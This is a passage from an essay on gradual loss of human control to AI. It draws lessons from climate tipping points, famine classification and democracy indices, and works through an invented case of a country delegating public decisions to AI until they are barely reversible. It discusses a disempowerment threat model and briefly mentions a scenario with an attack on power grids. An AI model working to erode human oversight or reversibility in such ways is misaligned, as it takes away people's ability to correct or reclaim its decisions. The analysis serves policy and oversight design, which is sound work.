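Researchers have also tried to find the temperatures at which parts of the climate would tip into a different state. In 2008, Timothy Lenton and others introduced the term "tipping element" for any part of the climate system more than about 1,000 km across that could do this. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lenton and his colleagues acknowledged that few tipping points had been convincingly established. They justified the search by citing "increasing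 political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets". The European Union had adopted its 2 °C limit twelve years earlier, so the limit did not come from this research, although the research could support it.

David Armstrong McKay and others published the best-known set of estimates in 2022. These are some of them, in degrees above pre-industrial temperatures:

| Tipping element | Best estimate | Range |
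|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C |

The ranges matter more than the best estimates. The world may already have crossed the tipping points for five elements if the low ends of the ranges are right, but it is still far from some of them if the high ends are. The Atlantic currents may not have a single threshold. Kopp and colleagues report that in at least some climate models, the currents collapse in some runs but not in others with the same emissions.

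In October 2025, the second *Global Tipping Points Report* announced that warm-water coral reefs were passing their tipping point, the first part of the Earth system to do so. It put the threshold at 1.2 °C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Bleaching had affected more than 80% of the world's reefs since 2023, but the announcement also depended on a revised threshold. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, which is above the new best estimate but below the one from 2022. Some reef scientists disagreed with the announcement, citing signs that corals can adapt. So experts can disagree about whether a system has tipped even when they have temperature measurements and a physical theory.

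### How anyone will know that warming has passed 1.5 °C

The Paris Agreement does not specify over how many years to average temperature or what "pre-industrial" means. Knutti and colleagues noted that the IPCC at the time used the term for 1750, a century before instrumental records of global temperature began. Scientists now usually measure warming against the average for 1850–1900.

Climate scientists average global temperature over many years because it rises and falls naturally. The largest natural cause is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. In 2018 the IPCC defined warming by a thirty-year average, and in 2021 it switched to twenty years. Under the 2021 definition, the world crosses 1.5 °C at the midpoint of the first twenty-year period whose average warming exceeds that limit. Governments had agreed on the limit six years before scientists adopted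 this definition.

Observations alone can confirm that warming has crossed 1.5 °C only about ten years after it happens. If the world crosses that level in 2030, confirmation would come around 2040. At the current rate of human-caused warming, 0.27 °C per decade, warming would by then have reached about 1.77 °C. In 2023, Richard Betts and others proposed averaging the last ten years of observations with forecasts for the next ten. This would give an answer immediately, but critics of the forecasts could dispute it.

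Until then, the answer depends heavily on the period someone chooses. The figures below come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Hausfather's *The first month above 2C* and the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31*, all published in 2026.

| Measure | Warming above 1850–1900 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 alone | 2.05 °C | Hausfather |
| January to September 2026 | About 1.47 °C | World Meteorological Organization |
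| Human-caused warming in 2025 | 1.37 °C | *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* |
| Average for 2016–2025 | 1.26 °C | *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* |

According to Le Quotidien's *Un record de température mondial en novembre* (2026), November 2026 was the first of the 1,043 months in its dataset to reach 2 °C of warming. On 28 November, the most abnormally warm day so far, the world was 2.3 °C warmer than on the same date in the late nineteenth century. A record El Niño caused part of this warming, so these figures don't mean that the world has broken the 2 °C limit.

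The European Union's Copernicus climate service considers it virtually certain that 2026 will be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, after 2024, and expects the 2023–2026 average to exceed that level too (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). In 2025, Emanuele Bevacqua and others found that the first single year above a given level of warming has usually fallen within the first twenty-year period whose average reaches that level. The heat of 2024 therefore suggests that the world has already entered that period for 1.5 °C, but can't show whether the midpoint has passed.

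Some scientists have estimated when warming crosses 1.5 °C without waiting for the long-term average. Early in 2025, the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued that the world had already reached 1.5 °C and would not drop back below it (ten Brinke, 2025, *‘Detective’ Hansen concludes*). The year 2025 was below 1.5 °C, so Hansen was wrong if he meant every year, but he may be right about the long-term average. Two later studies put the crossing in 2028 and 2029, and one of them found that current warming is statistically indistinguishable from 1.5 °C (ten Brinke, 2026, *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past*). These dates differ by only a few years, much less than we could expect from estimates of when humans lose their influence to AI.

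A global average also hides local differences. Many regions have already warmed by more than 1.5 °C and some by more than 2 °C (van Deelen, 2026). Knutti and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to set a limit by the global average if that would leave half the world in dangerous conditions.

### Whether talk of tipping points helps

Kopp and colleagues think researchers should stop using tipping points as a single framework for many different changes. People usually take the phrase to mean a sudden, self-sustaining change. The loss of an ice sheet sustains itself but takes centuries or longer. Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, seems to shrink in step with warming and could probably return.

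They also doubt that the idea of tipping points makes people act. In one experiment, some participants read about climate change as a steady process and others read about tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. Voters and politicians respond better to a recent flood than to an uncertain threshold that nobody can see being crossed.

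Kopp and colleagues' most important criticism is that people confuse negotiated limits with physical ones. In interviews and surveys in 2017, this confusion was common among participants in the international climate talks. Someone who believes that disaster begins at 1.5 °C may give up once the world passes it, or stop trusting scientists when no immediate disaster follows. Kopp and colleagues want people to treat the Paris limits as benchmarks for reducing harm, because every fraction of a degree matters, both above and below them.

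Lenton and colleagues define a tipping point by whether change sustains itself beyond a threshold, and explicitly allow for slow and reversible cases. This answers the complaint about ice sheets but moves the term further from its everyday meaning. Singling out changes that people can't undo also has a practical purpose. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), if the Amazon became savannah, it would not return to rainforest for several centuries even if temperatures fell to today's level. Governments would then have to plan for compensation and permanent adaptation, which they might not need after a temporary loss. Knutti and colleagues point out that uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also be a reason to stop earlier.

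Both sides seem partly right. Tipping points are a good reason to worry about warming, but they don't help much in choosing between a limit of 1.5 °C and one of 1.6 °C.

### Where the comparison with human influence fails

Some writers on AI already borrow from climate science. Kasirzadeh calls her accumulative hypothesis a "boiling frog scenario", and its critical thresholds closely resemble climate tipping points, so the same criticism applies to them. Kopp and colleagues warn that large social changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades, so blaming the last cause can be misleading. Dating the catastrophe in the MISTER scenario to the attack on the power grids would blame the last cause in this way.

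Others want to copy the institutions of climate policy. In 2023, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, and in 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Its reports have to be relevant to policy but cannot prescribe it. Such a panel could estimate how much influence people have lost, but like the IPCC it would have to leave governments to set the limit.

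Human influence does badly on the requirements that Knutti and colleagues set for a target quantity:

| Requirement | Global temperature | Human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear link to the harm | Complex but undisputed | Disputed, since some delegation benefits people |
| Accurate measurement, now and in the past | Instrumental records since about 1850 | Partial indicators, most of them indirect |
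| Understanding of how people affect it | Warming roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted | Models that disagree about whether a tipping point exists |
| Easy to communicate | A number of degrees | An idea that is easy to grasp but has no unit |

The carbon budget is the hardest part of climate policy to apply to slow AI risks. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming wherever and whenever someone emits it, so governments can convert a temperature limit into a total budget and argue about how to share it. Decisions delegated to AI vary much more in their effects, since automating one missile launch could reduce people's influence far more than automating a thousand parking fines. A government that set a limit on the loss of influence would have no obvious way to turn that limit into a quota for each ministry.

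People can also game a measure of influence much more easily than a temperature reading. A ministry could improve its score by having an official click "approve" on every decision its AI system makes, without changing any of the decisions.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* warns that political and funding decisions threaten some of the satellite and ocean measurements it uses. A government that depended less on its citizens would have even more reason to stop funding an index of how much influence they have.

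The climate example should also lower expectations of what a numerical limit can achieve. Governments agreed on 1.5 °C in 2015, with better measurements than anyone is likely to have for human influence. Greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes a year over 2015–2024, and the world will probably cross the limit within about fifteen years of setting it. Knutti and colleagues had objected from the start that 2 °C was a useful reference point for discussions but had not produced the necessary emissions cuts.

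### What could carry over

Governments can agree on a limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins, provided they leave a safety margin. A review of the 2 °C limit for the climate convention concluded in 2015 that warming up to that level should not be regarded as safe, and recommended treating the limit as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended". If studies suggested that a benefits agency loses the ability to recover its own skills when AI makes somewhere between 50% and 90% of its decisions, the government could set the limit at 40%. The ten-point margin would be a judgement, like the German council's 0.5 °C, and the government should present it as one.

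It should also publish the whole range. If officials announced only the middle figure, 70%, and nothing visible happened when the agency reached 71%, people would have less reason to believe the next warning. Kopp and colleagues suggest a useful test for any such threshold: specify what each organisation would do if, and only if, it knew the tipping point was close. If the agency would train more staff in any case, it doesn't need to know precisely where the tipping point is.

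Governments should agree on how to measure the loss before they need the answer. Climate negotiators left the averaging period open, so people now argue about whether the world has already crossed 1.5 °C. An index of human influence would need a fixed baseline, a named data source and an averaging period that suits the speed of the change. If the index fell by 4 points a year, the average of the last twenty years would be 38 points above the current level, while a five-year average would be only 8 points above it. The shorter average would be more affected by temporary events, such as a strike or a change of government, but a twenty-year average could easily reveal the point of no return too late.

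The control of acid rain may be a better precedent than the temperature limits. Otto and Held describe how countries that signed a treaty on air pollution began in the 1980s with a crude target, a 30% cut in national sulphur emissions, before anyone fully understood the damage. Research then let them replace it with "critical loads", the amount of pollution an ecosystem can absorb without harm. For AI, a government could start by requiring every public agency to keep enough trained staff to handle a fifth of its cases without AI. Nobody can show that a fifth is the right share, but agencies would know what they had to do, and the results of their drills would help the government choose a better figure.

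## Writing a rule and declaring it met: famine, democratic decline and a worked AI case

A crude quota for unaided work can improve as evidence comes in, but it doesn't set the point at which a country's loss becomes a catastrophe. Food agencies have a written rule for deciding when hunger has become famine, and political scientists have one for dating the decline of a democracy. Both rules deal with harm that builds gradually, and anyone writing a rule about AI can learn from the disputes over them.

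### How food agencies identify a famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of aid groups and international agencies that grades hunger from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (famine). Aid workers developed it in Somalia in 2004, and donors now use it to direct about $6 billion of aid a year. According to the IPC (2024), an area is in famine if it meets three conditions:

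- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

For children, the cut-off is four deaths per 10,000 each day (UN News, 2024). Even two deaths per 10,000 would mean 200 a day in a city of a million people, or about 6,000 a month.

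In Phase 4, "emergency", 15% to 30% of children are malnourished and one to two people per 10,000 die each day, according to USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022). In Phase 3, "crisis", 10% to 15% of children are malnourished.

An area's grade for food shortage depends on its worst-off fifth. *Inside the black box*, a study of how consistent the assessments are, gives the examples of an area with 20% of its people in Phase 4 or worse and another with 85%. Both areas count as Phase 4, so the grade alone doesn't show how many people need help.

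The result also depends on where analysts draw the boundary. Suppose 30% of the 100,000 people in a camp face an extreme lack of food, but only 5% of the 900,000 people in the surrounding district do. The camp meets the food test for famine, but if analysts treat the camp and district as one area, the figure is 7.5% and the area does not meet it.

Analysts rarely have good data on all three conditions, so the IPC has two grades of evidence. A famine is classified with "solid evidence" when there is clear evidence for all three, and with "reasonable evidence" when there is clear evidence for two and analysts judge from everything else they know that the area has probably met the third. The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, then checks the analysis. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning network, says that neither it nor other food security organisations will announce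 a famine without that review. The IPC only classifies famines, and leaves formal declarations to governments and international agencies.

The committee's decision on Gaza in August 2025 shows how this works. Analysts estimated that 30% of households in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, were in Phase 5, and child malnutrition was above the famine cut-off, but they couldn't reach a conclusion about deaths. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) did its own review of the evidence on deaths and concluded with reasonable evidence that there was a famine. It began work on 4 August and published its report on 22 August. Israel rejected the report as "unprofessional", according to SBS's *UN-backed global hunger monitor confirms famine in Gaza City*.

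The committee thought that conditions in neighbouring North Gaza were similar or worse, but recommended leaving it unclassified because of too little evidence. That November, the IPC's *Sudan* (2025) reported famine in the besieged towns of El Fasher and Kadugli but left the town of Dilling unclassified, also for lack of data, although conditions there were probably similar to those in Kadugli. A place can therefore go without a famine classification because it is too dangerous to count deaths there.

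### Delay and political pressure

A government that controls the data can delay a famine finding for months. In January 2024, the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières measured the upper arms of 659 children in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. Almost 25% were acutely malnourished, well above the 15% famine cut-off for that measure. The group published its findings in February, but the IPC did not announce a famine there for another six months, according to the Reuters investigation *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It’s failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). Satellite images of the camp's graveyards showed at least 1.6 new graves a day in March and at least 4 a day by November.

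Sudan's government had tried to get the survey thrown out. It also led the national working group that did the IPC's analysis, as governments do in most countries. Later that year, the group left out key malnutrition data and did not acknowledge famine, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times (2024). The government then suspended its participation in the IPC a day before the next famine report came out, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The head of one refugee charity told Masri and colleagues that the system gives "a veto to any belligerent party" that doesn't want a famine declared.

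Governments can also stop the analysis. Ethiopia's government broke with the IPC after a 2021 report that more than 350,000 people in the Tigray region were in Phase 5. The *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), an international report on food crises, still had no agreed data for the country. Pressure can also push estimates of hunger up. People familiar with the process said Houthi rebels exaggerated hunger in Yemen in 2023 to attract aid, which the Houthis denied.

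The IPC responded in November 2024 with a rule that its own experts must take over a government-led analysis within two weeks if evidence points to famine and the government is interfering or delaying. This seems sensible, but the experts would still lack data from places nobody can reach.

Even without interference, analysts seem reluctant to place an area above a cut-off. UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* describes a study of nearly 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023. An area enters Phase 3 when 20% of its people are in that phase or worse, and an unusual number of assessments fell just below 20%, especially where the data conflicted. The researchers estimated that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's estimate of 226.9 million. They suspect that analysts undercount for fear of being accused of exaggerating.

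*Inside the black box* examined 1,849 assessments and found that nearly all followed the official guidance, but the guidance allows a wide range of results from the same data. It also cites fieldwork that found households in Phases 4 and 5 extremely hard to tell apart.

The cut-offs may not suit every place. *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (2026) reports an argument by the epidemiologist L. H. Lumey and co-authors that the IPC designed its death-rate cut-offs for rural Africa. People in a richer city may start out healthier, so mass starvation could be well advanced before two in 10,000 die each day.

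The worst delays can come after a warning. The IPC repeatedly warned of famine in Somalia before July 2011, but large amounts of aid arrived only after it classified parts of the country as in famine. About 258,000 people died, almost half of them before that classification. Donors had other reasons to hesitate, including attacks on aid workers and militants' control of the region. Still, a top level with a name as powerful as "famine" may encourage people to wait for it.

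### How researchers date democratic decline

Political scientists at the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) score countries' electoral democracy each year from 0 to 1, relying partly on expert judgements. Their Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset identifies periods when a country's score changed substantially. Under the rules in Edgell, Maerz and colleagues' *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (2020), a decline has to begin with a drop of at least 0.01 in one year and reach at least 0.10 in total. The episode ends if the score rises by 0.03 in a year, rises by 0.10 more gradually, or goes five years without another drop of 0.01.

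Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2030 and then 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69. By 2034 it has lost 0.11, so researchers can say that it is in an episode of decline that began in 2031. Nobody could have known this in 2031, because most small drops don't grow into large ones. If the score had risen from 0.75 back to 0.78 in 2033, there would have been no episode. The rule therefore gives a reliable date for the onset, but only some years afterwards.

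A country can have an episode of decline and remain a democracy, as South Korea did from 2008 to 2016. Researchers count democracy as ended only if the country becomes an autocracy without meaningful elections for national office, or becomes an autocracy with flawed elections and then either holds a flawed election or stays that way for five years. According to Our World in Data (2026), only about 32% of episodes in either direction, towards democracy or away from it, produce a change between democracy and autocracy. If the data end before the outcome is clear, researchers record it as "uncertain".

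The rule can miss slow losses. A country whose score fell by 0.009 every year would never have the initial drop of 0.01 that an episode requires, so it could lose 0.18 in twenty years without one. Edgell and colleagues let users change the settings but generally advise against it. They warn that changing the five-year rule to another length could greatly change which episodes appear. They chose five years because elections are typically that far apart.

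Researchers also disagree about the scores. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show little sign of a recent worldwide decline. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier. V-Dem researchers replied that they found no good evidence of this and that the supposedly objective indicators involve judgement too. A panel rating human influence over several decades could also be suspected of becoming gloomier, so some indicators that don't depend on the raters' mood, such as the results of drills, would help.

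### The parts of a rule

The famine and democracy rules make different choices about nearly everything:

| Part of the rule | Famine | Democratic decline |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Food shortage, child malnutrition and deaths | One index of electoral democracy |
| Cut-offs | 20%, 30% and 2 per 10,000 a day | A drop of 0.01 in a year and 0.10 in total |
| Period | Usually weeks or months | Years, with pauses of up to five |
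| Baseline | None, since the same levels apply everywhere | The year before the first drop |
| Who decides | Analysts classify, a committee reviews, and governments or agencies declare | Researchers apply a published formula |
| Warnings below the top level | Phases 3 and 4, and a separate "risk of famine" | None |

A formula is harder to manipulate than a committee's decision, because anyone with the data can check the result. But the result is only as reliable as the index the formula uses, and a formula can't take account of a bombed clinic or a ministry that has stopped answering questions. A rule about human influence would probably need both a formula and a committee. The published formula could trigger a review automatically, and the committee could then decide whether the data are misleading.

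The committee shouldn't depend on the institutions it is judging. If the ministry that runs a country's AI systems also led the working group, it would have the same conflict of interest as Sudan's government. The ministry might also exaggerate its loss of skill to get money for training, as the Houthis allegedly exaggerated hunger. The committee should therefore be able to start a review on its own initiative, take over a delayed analysis and run surprise drills.

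A rule also has to specify what happens when data are missing. The IPC leaves such areas unclassified, which is honest, but doing the same in a rule about AI would reward offices for hiding their results. The rule could instead immediately move an office that refused to hold a drill to a warning level below the top one.

### A worked case

This case and all its numbers are invented. A country hands public decisions to AI over 20 years. Every five years, an independent panel measures the share of decisions without effective human review, meaning review by someone who could really have decided otherwise. The panel uses drills to estimate how long restoring human operation would take. It then estimates the chance that people will ever reverse the delegation.

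The panel values the country's future at 100 if people reverse the delegation, 20 if they don't, and 0 if they die out. It treats extinction as so unlikely that it can leave it out of the forecast, so

expected value = 100 × (chance of reversal) + 20 × (1 − chance of reversal).

| Year | Decisions without effective human review | Time to restore human operation | Chance of a successful reversal | Expected value |
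|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 month | 95% | 96 |
| 5 | 30% | 6 months | 85% | 88 |
| 10 | 55% | 3 years | 55% | 64 |
| 15 | 80% | 10 years | 20% | 36 |
| 20 | 95% | 25 years | 3% | 22.4 |

These are the panel's estimates at each survey, not a forecast from year 0. They also cover only one country, so they would describe an existential catastrophe only if the rest of the world were in much the same position.

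Suppose the law counts a loss as catastrophic if it removes more than half of the future's expected value (an α of 50%). Measured from year 0, that happens when expected value falls below 48. Expected value is 64 in year 10 and 36 in year 15, so the country crosses the threshold between those surveys, in about year 13 if the decline was steady.

If the law compared each survey only with the one before, no fall would count as a catastrophe. The falls are 8%, 27%, 44% and 38%, all less than half, yet the country has lost 77% of the original expected value by the end.

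A single-incident rule like California's wouldn't apply either, even if the unreviewed share reached 100%, because the case involves no incident, no deaths and no property damage.

Another possible rule sets a limit on restoration time. Five years is a reasonable choice for the same reason that V-Dem's researchers chose it. If restoring human operation takes longer than the time between elections, no government can finish it before voters can replace that government. Assuming steady change between surveys, the country passes this limit in about year 11. A one-year limit, which the country passes in about year 6, would serve as a warning.

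An assessor can also adapt the democracy rule by treating the share of decisions with effective human review as an index. The share falls from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first five years, or 0.04 a year. By year 3 it has fallen by 0.12, so an assessor with yearly data could say that a decline began in year 1. Year 1 is a good date for the onset, but it doesn't indicate how bad the loss will be.

| Rule | Approximate date | First five-yearly survey to show it |
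|---|---|---|
| Share with human review falls by 0.01 in a year and 0.10 in total | Confirmed in year 3, dated to year 1 | Year 5 |
| Restoration takes more than one year | Year 6 | Year 10 |
| Restoration takes more than five years | Year 11 | Year 15 |
| Expected value has more than halved since year 0 | Year 13 | Year 15 |
| Chance of reversal is below 5% | Year 19 | Year 20 |
| Expected value more than halves in five years | Never | Never |
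| Single incident | Never | Never |

The same country therefore reaches a threshold in year 3, year 19 or never, even though everyone agrees on the facts. Infrequent surveys can also delay the finding. If the panel learns only in year 15 that the country crossed the expected-value threshold in year 13, the chance of reversal has dropped from 35% to 20% in those two years, and restoration takes ten years instead of seven.

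### How much the verdict depends on the inputs

With these values, the expected-value rule reduces to whether the chance of reversal is below 35%. The panel's estimate of that chance could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. Since the chance falls by 7 points a year between years 10 and 15, an error of that size would move the date by about a year and a half in either direction, which seems tolerable.

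The choice of baseline matters more. If the law had taken effect in year 10, with losses measured from that year, expected value would have had to fall below 32, and the date would have been between years 16 and 17. By then the chance of reversal would have been only 15%.

The result depends most on the value assigned to the future without a reversal, which the panel set at 20. For someone who values a comfortable life under AI rule at 50, expected value fell from 97.5 to 51.5 over the 20 years, so it never halved. The same is true for any value above about 47. With α at 90%, the rule can't be met even on the panel's own values, because a 90% loss from 96 would leave 9.6, and the future is always worth at least 20. The panel should work out such limits before a legislature adopts the rule, or it may spend 20 years monitoring a threshold that can't be crossed.

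The limit on restoration time avoids these disputes about value, and the country can test it with drills. But it can be badly misleading by itself. A country might be able to restore human operation in a month yet have only a 10% chance of doing so, because every party depends on money from AI companies. Another might need eight years but have a government, an opposition and a public determined to do it. The restoration limit therefore seems better for warnings, which should be quick and hard to dispute. For the final declaration, a committee should also consider the chance of reversal.

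The committee could borrow the IPC's two grades of evidence. Suppose the law requires that more than half of decisions lack effective review, that restoration takes over five years, and that expected value has more than halved. The country meets these conditions in about years 9, 11 and 13 respectively. By year 12 the committee would have clear evidence for the first two, and expected value would be about 53, close enough to the threshold of 48 that the committee might reasonably judge the third condition met. Accepting reasonable evidence would let it declare about a year sooner, at the risk of declaring slightly too early.

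### Declaring too late

A late declaration is harmful here because the country loses its chance of recovery fastest just before and after it crosses the threshold. Expected value falls by 28 between years 10 and 15, compared with 8 in the first five years. A committee that spent years 10 to 15 asking for better data would lose more than a quarter of the future's original value.

Famine declarations also come late, since the rule requires that people are already dying, but a famine can end if food arrives. The Gaza report said that people could halt and reverse the famine there because it was entirely man-made. By contrast, if a rule for existential catastrophe applies only when recovery is nearly impossible, people can do little by the time it is met. The rule that requires a chance of reversal below 5%, for example, would not be met until year 19. A government needs a rule that applies while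 the chance of reversal is still substantial, even though some of the losses declared catastrophic under it will turn out not to be permanent.

### Declaring too early

An early declaration can also do harm. If the government removed AI from its offices in year 3, people might wait longer for benefits or medical treatment and get worse decisions, to prevent a loss that might have stopped by itself. A minister could use a declared catastrophe as an excuse for emergency powers. After a false alarm, people may ignore the next warning.

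A warning can be sound even if it doesn't come true. In September 2026, the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) warned that floods caused by El Niño could lead to famine. According to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026), the IPC withdrew the warning for displaced people in the city of Baidoa in November because the worst-case flooding had not happened and was unlikely before the end of the year. The displaced people were still in Phase 4. The IPC uses "risk of famine" for a realistic worst case, not for what it thinks most likely. If it issued ten such warnings, each with a 20% chance of coming true, we would expect about eight not to come true.

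A successful warning can look like a mistake too. If donors respond in time and prevent a famine, critics can say there was never going to be one. Hope Michelson, who led the study of undercounting, told UC Santa Barbara that correct and effective assessments are in a sense always wrong. A committee that persuaded a government to retrain its staff would face the same problem.

How sure a committee should be before announcing something depends on what the announcement would lead to. Suppose a warning in year 6 makes the government freeze further delegation, which loses 4 units of value because services are slower and more expensive. The freeze keeps the chance of reversal where it is, and expected value stays at about 83. Suppose that without the freeze, the decline would continue until a declaration stopped it in year 13, when expected value would be about 47. The warning would then prevent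 a loss of 36 units but lose 4, so it is worth issuing if the chance of such a decline is more than 11%.

Damage to the committee's credibility raises this figure. Suppose a false alarm makes the government 20 percentage points less likely to act on the next real warning, and acting on that warning would also bring a net gain of 32 units. A false alarm then loses a further 6.4 units on average, and the committee should issue the warning only if the chance of a decline is above about 25%, which is still well below an even chance.

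A top-level declaration needs stronger evidence. Suppose that in year 13 it starts an emergency programme to take back most decisions, which reduces expected value by 15 units but at least stops it from falling further. If the decline would otherwise have continued to year 20, the programme prevents a loss of about 25 units. The declaration is therefore worth making only if the chance that the decline would have continued is above 60%. These figures are also invented, but the higher threshold is a good reason to have several levels, each with its own standard of evidence and consequences.

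In October 2026, the IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) gave such a lower-level warning about worsening hunger in Darfur and Kordofan. The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported that child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur had already passed the famine cut-off. An aid agency could act on that figure without waiting to learn if the camps met the other two conditions for famine. The rule for the invented country could work the same way if it set out in advance what the government had to do at each level. For example, when restoration took more than a year, every ministry might have to stop delegating and start training staff, without a vote or further study.

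The country also needs a rule for withdrawing a declaration. If the five-year limit applied in both directions and the restoration time varied between 4.8 and 5.2 years, the government would declare a catastrophe and cancel it every few surveys. V-Dem's rule partly avoids this problem, because the rise that ends a decline has to be three times as large as the drop that begins one. The committee could withdraw a declaration only after two drills in a row showed that restoration would take less than three years. It should publish its reasons, as the IPC did for Baidoa, and say whether it had been wrong about the danger or the danger had passed.
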